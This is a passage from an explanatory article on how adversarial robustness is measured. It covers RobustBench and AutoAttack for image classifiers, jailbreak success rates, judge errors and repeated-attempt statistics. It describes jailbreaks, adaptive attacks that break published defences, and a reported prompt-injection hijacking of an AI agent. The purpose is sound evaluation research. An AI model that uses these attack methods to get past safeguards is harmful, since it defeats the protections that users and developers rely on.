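# Measuring adversarial robustness together with the cost of attack

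## What a robustness score measures and why attack cost matters

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. To measure it, researchers alter inputs or write new ones to try to make the system fail, then report the failures as a percentage. People use these percentages to argue that one system is safer than another or that a new defence has helped.

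Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The two pictures look the same to a person. The change was too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example.

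The second kind of failure concerns chatbots. A developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a public figure. Somebody rewords the request, and the chatbot writes the article. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse.

### The threat model

A claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every designer of a defence to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including available resources. Without one, they argue, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

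The definition of a successful attack varies. Against an image classifier, any wrong label may count as a success, or only one particular wrong label. The owner of a malware detector may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and hardly at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. In practice, the dividing line is often access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Grey-box attacks fall between the two; the attacker may, for example, know the model's design but not its weights. Testers deliberately make the strong assumption of white-box access because a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything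 also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

An attacker's permitted changes are easiest to define for images. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog doesn't show that a model is easy to fool, so researchers cap the perturbation size, which is the distance between the altered input and the original. A common cap is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ε is usually 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

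Chatbots have no such cap. A harmful answer is harmful however the question is worded, so researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*. The attacker is then limited only by effort. A budget is the most effort an attacker may spend, in a stated unit such as attempts or dollars. Image researchers often call ε a budget too, which is confusing because ε limits how far the altered picture may be from the original, not the work of finding it.

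### Robust accuracy, attack success rate and the judge

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within set limits. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) sets out a strict version, which counts an image only if no permitted alteration would change its label. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. One network in the study labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

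The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted inputs or requests on which an attack succeeds. ASR and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) measures ASR only on images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, but measures robust accuracy on the whole test set. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 360 of those, the ASR is 360 out of 900, or 40%, and robust accuracy is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%.

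Both are averages, and an average can hide very fragile cases. Jung and Szyller created such cases by giving false labels to 1% of the training images, choosing images near the border between two categories. They then tested how often a small alteration would bring back the true label. With the same cap on perturbation size, the attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images and restored the true label on 91.10% of the planted images whose false labels the classifier had learned. Because the planted images were chosen for fragility, the second figure doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in general, but it does show how far the worst cases can be from the average.

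Deciding whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded requires reading the answer, whereas for a classifier it only requires comparing two labels. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the person or program that makes this decision the judge, and a judge can be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack that uses rarely written languages. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge counted any reply free of stock refusal phrases as a success, but on only 2.7% when the judge was a language model that scored whether replies were specific and convincing. Part of the reason is that some replies merely translated the request back into English, including 31 of the 50 read from one model.

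### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Nobody can test every permitted alteration of an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may move up or down by as many as eight steps, there are up to 17 to the power of 3,072 variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count an image as robust if all of them fail. An attack not yet devised might succeed on a few of these images, but no new attack can undo an earlier success. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker would achieve under the same limits.

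Defences have often been much less robust than first reported. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of strong automatic attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than first reported for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had reportedly cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, but a better attack reached 100%.

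Static attacks, which are fixed in advance and do not change in response to the target, are the easiest way to get such flattering results. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues already considered tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, but testers returned to them with chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

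For some classifiers, one can prove that no alteration up to a certain size will change the label of a given image. Such a proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on robustness for that image. It doesn't cover other images, and Carlini and colleagues noted that computing it is often infeasible unless the designers built the network with the proof in mind. Proofs are even harder to obtain for chatbots, because they require a formal definition of harm, and Rando and colleagues find that nobody has one.

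For chatbots, the upper-bound argument also requires that every success the judge counts is real. A judge that mislabels a translation exercise as a defamatory letter makes the model look weaker than it is, so the measured robustness may be higher or lower than the true robustness.

### Ten attempts and the work factor

Attackers can raise their success rate by repeating the same attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues tested something similar on Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, by sending it 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their judges counted any reply as a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the model gave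 at least one apparently harmful reply to half of the requests according to the language-model judge, and to all of them according to the judge that looked for refusal phrases. Some of those replies were incoherent, so the larger figure is not very reliable.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how a robustness score depends on the number of attempts the tester allows. Two models are asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the tester allows ten attempts, both models score 100% attack success, even though the second took ten times as much effort to attack. If the tester allows nine, the first still scores 100% but the second scores 0%, though neither model has changed. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone how much the models differ,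 and would need the whole success-budget curve, which plots attack success against the amount spent.

In computer security, the missing quantity has long been called the work factor, meaning the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. A person typing one every five seconds would need 26 days without a break to try them all, while a program trying a million a second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is strong enough therefore depends on how fast the attacker can guess.

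Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge chatbots in the same way. They argue that attackers have finite means and expect a return, so a defender only needs to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues instead wanted to know whether a defence works at all, so they deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours.

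The two positions are closer than they look, because a cost figure depends on the quality of the attacks used to measure it. If testers use clumsy attacks, the system will appear expensive to break. The measured cost is therefore also an upper bound, since a better attack may cost far less. The comparison with passwords is limited, because one can count the possible passwords, but most real break-ins come from finding a mistake in the system, and no one can reliably say how long that search will take. Jailbreaking looks much more like searching for a mistake than guessing a password. Once someone has published a jailbreak, the next attacker may spend little more than it costs to copy it.

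There is also the matter of what to count. Four units are in use:

- Queries. A target call is one response from the system under attack; an attacker call is one response from a helper model that the attacker uses to write attacks. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, take target calls as their main unit, partly because providers ration them and may suspend an account that sends too many suspicious requests.
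- Computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of the arithmetic involved. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer it because it does not depend on the make of the machine.
- Money. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) of the research organisation FAR.AI gives dollar prices, including entries of the form "more than $c" where testers found no break. Statisticians call such an entry a censored result: the cost is known only to exceed some amount.
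- Time, either a machine's or a skilled person's.

Researchers can convert computation into hours or dollars if they know the hardware and prices. Converting it into queries is harder, because two attacks that use equal computation may send very different numbers of requests to the target. Outsiders also cannot measure the computation inside a commercial model. The choice of unit can change how we interpret the ten-attempt example. If each attempt costs one cent, attacking the more resistant model costs ten cents instead of one, which would deter nobody. But if the provider closes an account after five refused requests, the attacker may never reach the tenth attempt.

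Many evaluations don't measure effort. Jung and Szyller say an audit should consider computing cost, but they do not measure it. The usual success rate for chatbots counts every success equally, whether it took one query or the entire budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tries to fix this by giving less credit for successes that took more steps. The result is a composite index, one number computed from several measures.

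Any index that combines attack success and effort requires someone to choose how to weigh one against the other. If the index divides success by cost, for example, an attack that works on half of all requests at one dollar per request gets the same score as one that works on every request at two dollars per request. A defender who cannot tolerate a single failure would not treat these attacks as equal, so a single number may hide differences that matter.

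## When two attack success rates can be compared

Any score that combines attack success with cost depends on a success rate, so any faults in that rate carry over to the score. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when a difference between two success rates is evidence that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another.

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat these percentages as estimates of survival probabilities in a wider population. Now suppose the researchers had followed patients on the new treatment for two years and patients on the usual one for three. Adding patients would not make the two rates comparable, because two-year and three-year survival are different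 quantities. Medical researchers would be unlikely to make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find its equivalent in well-known studies of jailbreaks.

An attack success rate is also an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a harmful request from a certain population. If the true probability is 50% and the tester uses 100 requests, the measured rate will usually fall between 40% and 60%. More requests narrow that range, but they don't help if the test estimates the wrong probability.

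To say which probability they mean, testers need a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues divide into three parts:

- The success criterion defines which answers count as harmful.
- The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the test requests should represent.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself or must develop it on another model.

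In an actual test, a judge stands in for the success criterion and a list of perhaps 100 requests stands in for the population.

The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded. If the tester collects 50 answers to each request, one harmful answer may be enough to count that request as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues call a rate calculated this way a Top-1 rate, and a rate based on a single answer per request a one-shot rate. Other researchers use "Top-1" for the success rate of the single jailbreak that works best across all requests, so readers can't tell from the label alone which rate was measured.

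Two attack success rates can be compared fairly if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim being made. Measurement validity means that each measured rate accurately estimates its probability. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year survival rate violates coherence, and calculating survival from hospital records that list some dead patients as living violates validity. A precise definition does not guarantee either requirement is met. For example, one could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and count such answers perfectly without learning anything about safety.

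### One answer against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded 89% of the time against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two rates were measured. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request under each of 49 model settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring program then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran a 500-step search for each request but produced only one answer for the judge.

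If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack with p = 1% would therefore score about 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation, where k = 392, and 1% under the rule for GCG.

The 89% and 31% success rates therefore don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, for instance by trying 392 of the 500 prompts its search produced.

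Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 answers per model. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the choice of words is most random. The Top-1 rate over 49 answers, however, rose with temperature. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

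The Top-1 rate can rise while the average stays flat because some requests become more likely to succeed and others less likely. At low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a request tends to work almost always or almost never, and repeating it gains little. At higher temperature, many requests become less likely to succeed, while others go from practically no chance to a small one. With a 5% chance per try, 49 tries give a 92% chance of at least one success.

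The number of attempts also affects how a jailbreak compares with a plain request. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sampling only one answer to the unaltered request as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%, while the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate rose to 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, researchers who give a jailbreak 50 tries should give the plain request 50 tries too, or readers can't tell how much the jailbreak added.

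### Why the average chance is not enough

The success rate after many tries can be calculated from the one-shot rate only if every request is equally hard. If each request has a 10% chance of success per try, the success rate after 20 tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If instead half of the requests have a 20% chance and the other half have none, the one-shot rate is still 10%, but after 20 tries the attacker has succeeded on nearly 99% of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% of all requests.

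For a given average success rate per try, variation between requests always lowers the success rate after repeated tries. The attacker wastes tries on requests that would have succeeded anyway and on others that hardly ever will.

In a 2025 post on its *Technical Blog*, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported trying to hijack an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, by planting malicious instructions in the data it read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, fewer than one in a billion would have failed all 25 times. For a fifth of them to fail, some must have had a chance of about 6% or less per attempt. CAISI also found large differences between the tasks, and noted that an attack that rarely succeeds in stealing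 a user's files may matter more than one that often succeeds in sending a harmless email.

Measuring success after 1,000 tries directly means sending every request 1,000 times. A cheaper method comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SABER, gives each request its own fixed chance of success and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The tester sends each request n times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted curve gives the share of requests that still resist after N tries. When N is large, this share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which leads to their main formula:

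success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The parameter α reflects how many requests have a chance close to zero. A small α means there are many, so additional tries gain little. To halve the share of requests that still resist, an attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many tries. That is twice as many if α is 1, but about 76 times as many if α is 0.16, the value Feng and colleagues found for one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. (They remark at one point that a small α makes the risk grow quickly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

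SABER was tested on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. It used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, and the predictions were compared with rates established from 10,000 tries per request. They were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of tries, was off by 12.0 points because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. For an attack that randomly alters the text, aimed at GPT-4.1-mini, the measured rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

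SABER's accuracy depends on the assumed curve, a Beta distribution, which passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. This distribution gives every request some chance above zero, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the example with half the requests at 0%, the actual rate could never exceed 50%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that allows for a share of unbreakable requests, but a short test can't easily tell those from very hard ones. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per try has about a 90% chance of showing no success in 100 tries, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

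### Harmful requests that are not harmful

Even when two rates estimate comparable quantities, the test requests may be poor examples of what the tester wants to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found some that didn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

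They examined the ten "political activities" requests because Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI bans such activities. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, complying with one request would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. Asked whether it could produce posts for a political campaign, Llama 3 requested more details and wrote no posts. Other readers might sort the borderline cases differently, but a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a safeguard is failing.

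Comparisons between categories are also less reliable when the requests in one are more extreme than those in another. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about crime are extreme, a model may comply more often with the adult-content requests even if its safeguards are equally strong in both areas.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and a tester needs to know the rate of each. The hit rate is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one answer per request, the expected result is:

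observed rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally safe systems appear to differ. Attacks succeed half the time against both, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
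| Hit rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |

Out of 1,000 attacks on each system, the judge correctly counts 380 successes against system A and wrongly counts 80 failures as successes. For system B, the figures are 450 and 150. System B therefore looks less safe, with a measured attack success rate of 60% against 46% for system A, although the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both.

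Two judges can rank the same models in opposite orders. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored attacks on two Anthropic models with two judges. Under a rule-based judge, the attack worked on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but under a ChatGPT judge the figures were 64% and 36%. As Nguyen and colleagues note, disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the two may define success differently.

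If the tester knows the two error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For system A this gives (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), and for system B (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), so both return to 50%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates their error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers.

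The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). A judge that barely meets this condition is of little use. With a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, the tester divides by 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, and adds that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. In the example above, applying system A's error rates to system B would give 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. Testers therefore need labelled answers from each system or attack they compare.

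*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) showed more clearly how much judges vary, using human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's judge correctly classified as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests. It reached 58% for Google's Gemma 27B, a larger model. These figures probably understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

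Repeated tries make false alarms more damaging, because each new answer gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would, over 50 independent tries, count about 39.5% of requests as successes even if every attack had failed. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate was Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. It fell to last place when the paper multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed, and it may be too severe for requests with several flagged answers, since one harmful answer is enough for the attack to succeed.

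SABER has the same weakness. It predicts how many attempts the judge will count as successes, so even a perfect forecast would include the judge's mistakes. For random text alterations against Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues measured 97.6% success after 1,000 tries with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

### Choosing the threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues present their two requirements as sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Using an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A tester comparing the risk of toxic speech in English and French needs different test material for each language but the same definition of toxic speech. Running the same test on two versions of a model can mislead if the developer trained the newer version on the test questions. One verified success is enough, without any comparison, if the aim is only to show that someone can break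 a system.

The requirements don't determine which threat model to use. One could fairly compare two attacks with one try each, or with 392 tries each, and get opposite answers. Feng and colleagues found that the ADV-LLM attack did better than random text alterations against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try but fell behind by the fifteenth; similarly, He and colleagues found reversals when they varied the number of calls. The first few tries matter most if the provider suspends suspicious accounts, but someone running an open model on their own computer can make thousands of tries.

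Giving each attack the same number of tries is not enough to make their success rates comparable, because one attack may also call a helper model many times or run a long calculation beforehand, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Chouldechova and colleagues include the attacker's resources among the conditions for comparison, but leave the tester to decide what resources a realistic attacker would have.

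## RobustBench: a reproducible leaderboard for image classifiers

Robustness scores are easier to compare for image classifiers than for chatbots, since all testers can use the same pictures, the same judge and the same limit on perturbation size. Published scores were still unreliable for years because designers usually chose which attacks to test their own defences against.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted in *RobustBench* that researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but that it was often unclear which defences worked and which only obstructed the usual attacks. Outsiders had broken many defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore created RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose maintainers run the same strong attack on every model. Earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had covered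 only the defences available by their deadlines, and the website RobustML relied on volunteers, who too rarely attacked the defences it listed.

### How a model gets its score

The main ranking uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the usual cap of 8/255. RobustBench also has rankings for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For ImageNet the cap is 4/255, and the maintainers use a fixed random sample of 5,000 images to save time.

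AutoAttack consists of four attacks that run in turn, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first two follow the classifier's gradient, which shows how its output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack. Testers don't have to tune any settings, so they are less likely to weaken the attack by accident.

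The project's documentation, copied on the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, includes an example that tests a 2019 model on 50 images. The model labelled 46 of them correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those and the second on one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the 50 (52%) correct. A simpler attack had left 58%. With all four attacks and all 10,000 images, the same model scores 59.53%, so 50 images are far too few for a ranking.

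RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradient almost everywhere, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. These designs often make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, and no standard attack works reliably on all such classifiers. Croce and colleagues admitted that the exclusions could discourage useful research, since randomness can genuinely improve robustness. They preferred a narrower leaderboard with reliable scores, and promised to relax the rules if better standard attacks appeared.

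To enter a model, a designer must also have a public paper and share the model's weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove it later.

The scores are highly repeatable. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 model with four random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was only 0.016 percentage points. Software versions had a larger effect, changing a model's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, or eight images out of 5,000, so the maintainers also specified which versions to use.

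A model's score also depends on the choice of test images, and repeating the attack doesn't show by how much. For a model with a robust accuracy near 74%, the standard error from sampling 10,000 images is about 0.44 percentage points. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both are tested on the same images and often fail on the same ones. Even so, a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one training method is better.

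### The top entries, and entries that later attacks lowered

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, for a model that labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 were at the bottom of that ranking, with scores between 0% and 1.35%. The best CIFAR-100 model had a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The documentation listed a top score of 59.68% for ImageNet. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository's last change as 31 March 2025.

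The leaderboard has one column for a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for its lowest robust accuracy under any attack so far, and it ranks models by the second. Anyone can submit an attack that lowers a score. This matters because a designer can, even unintentionally, build a defence that resists AutoAttack in particular.

One example is MeanSparse, which adds a step to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported a record of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, up from 73.71% for the same network without the added step. An attack adapted to the step then lowered the figure to 73.10%. Much the same happened to other defences that build on an existing network:

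| Defence and dataset | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy | Underlying network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (largest network) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (smaller network) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| MeanSparse, ImageNet (Swin-L) | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

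In all five cases, the defended network appeared one to five points more robust than the underlying network under AutoAttack alone, but was slightly less robust under the best known attack. Testers lowered the last entry's figure partly by reusing images they had altered to fool the underlying network. The figures for the underlying networks are also upper bounds and may fall, but AutoAttack works best on ordinary networks like these.

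RobustBench's maintainers try to detect such cases automatically. They noticed a warning sign in a defence by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Square Attack was far more effective than the gradient attacks even though it uses less information, which suggests that the defence was obstructing the gradient. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. However, the leaderboard shows no such warning for MeanSparse, so a score without a warning may still be unreliable.

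### Comparing architectures

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Most of the top CIFAR-10 entries are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. WideResNet-28-10 appears on the leaderboard with scores from 0% to 67.73%, depending on how it was trained, so the number of WideResNets near the top doesn't show that they are the most robust architecture.

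The most successful method is adversarial training, in which designers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Entries differ in how much computation and data they used for this. The top-ranked network is larger than the fifth-ranked one and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, compared with 50 million for the fifth.

ImageNet models also differ in image resolution. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has nearly three times as many values as one of 224 by 224, which gives the classifier more detail but the attacker more values to change. Croce and colleagues apply the same limit on the change to each value for every model and treat resolution as a design choice. They acknowledge that attacks at different resolutions are then not fully comparable.

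A standard attack can also favour one design. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ImageNet models, with perturbations capped at 8/255. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, and Swin-L is a transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another. ConvNeXt-L was more robust under C&W, an older attack (35.96% to 34.00%). Swin-L was slightly ahead under APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack (31.95% to 31.81%). ConvNeXt-L led again under SDM, a new gradient attack (30.56% to 29.69%). The ranking depended on the attack, so a claim that one architecture is more robust should hold under several strong attacks.

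*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a controlled comparison. They trained a transformer on the same 50 million synthetic images as an earlier WideResNet, for the same 2,000 passes through the data. The transformer reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10, against 70.69% for the WideResNet, and needed 44% less computation to label an image. But they used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and chose their own balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. Changing that balance alone moved the transformer's score between 70.69% and 71.31%, a range as large as its lead over the WideResNet.

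Requiring the same optimiser for both models would also have been unfair, because the transformer trained badly with the WideResNet's optimiser and labelled only 75.06% of unaltered images correctly. A smaller WideResNet did about equally well with either optimiser, at 67.31% and 67.42% robust accuracy.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) applied the same training scheme to convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet, and the convolutional networks did better. Among the small models, a ConvNeXt scored 49.46% and a transformer 48.08%; among the larger ones, the scores were 56.14% and 54.66%. Which kind of network is more robust may therefore depend on the dataset and the designs compared.

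To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train each design on the same real and synthetic images, at the same resolution, with the same form of adversarial training and the same total computation. They would tune each design separately but with equal effort, and train it with several random seeds. They would then run the same set of attacks on every model, including attacks adapted to each design, and count an image as robust only if all of them failed. They would also need several sizes of each design, because no single pair of networks can match in parameters, computation per image and training computation at once. This experiment would take a lot of computation, but comparing leaderboard entries can't replace it.

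### Does more training computation help?

In 2024, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues asked in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* how much longer computing power could drive progress. The best CIFAR-10 score had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, and many of the leading models were very large networks that industrial labs had trained on big budgets. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from the FLOPs used in training, and found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

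They also had difficulty reproducing some of the leading methods exactly, and suspected that small changes in the training set-up were the cause. RobustBench doesn't solve this problem, because anyone can check a model's score with the released weights, but it may still be impossible to train another model that scores as well from the paper's description.

Scores have risen since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas for the best network size and amount of training data at each level of computation, and one of their models holds the RobustBench record of 73.71%. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a larger transformer, but the April 2026 leaderboard does not include this result. They trained the model for 10,000 passes through the data; the same design scored 72.17% after 2,000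 passes. Training five times as long added 2.8 points, which fits the finding that additional computation brings limited returns.

The gain on ImageNet was larger. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a network with one billion parameters, trained on a billion images, that reached 71.0% under AutoAttack. RobustBench's documentation doesn't list this network, and its best ImageNet entry is 11 points lower. A leaderboard contains only the models that people submit, so its top score can lag behind the best published result.

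### The cost of the test

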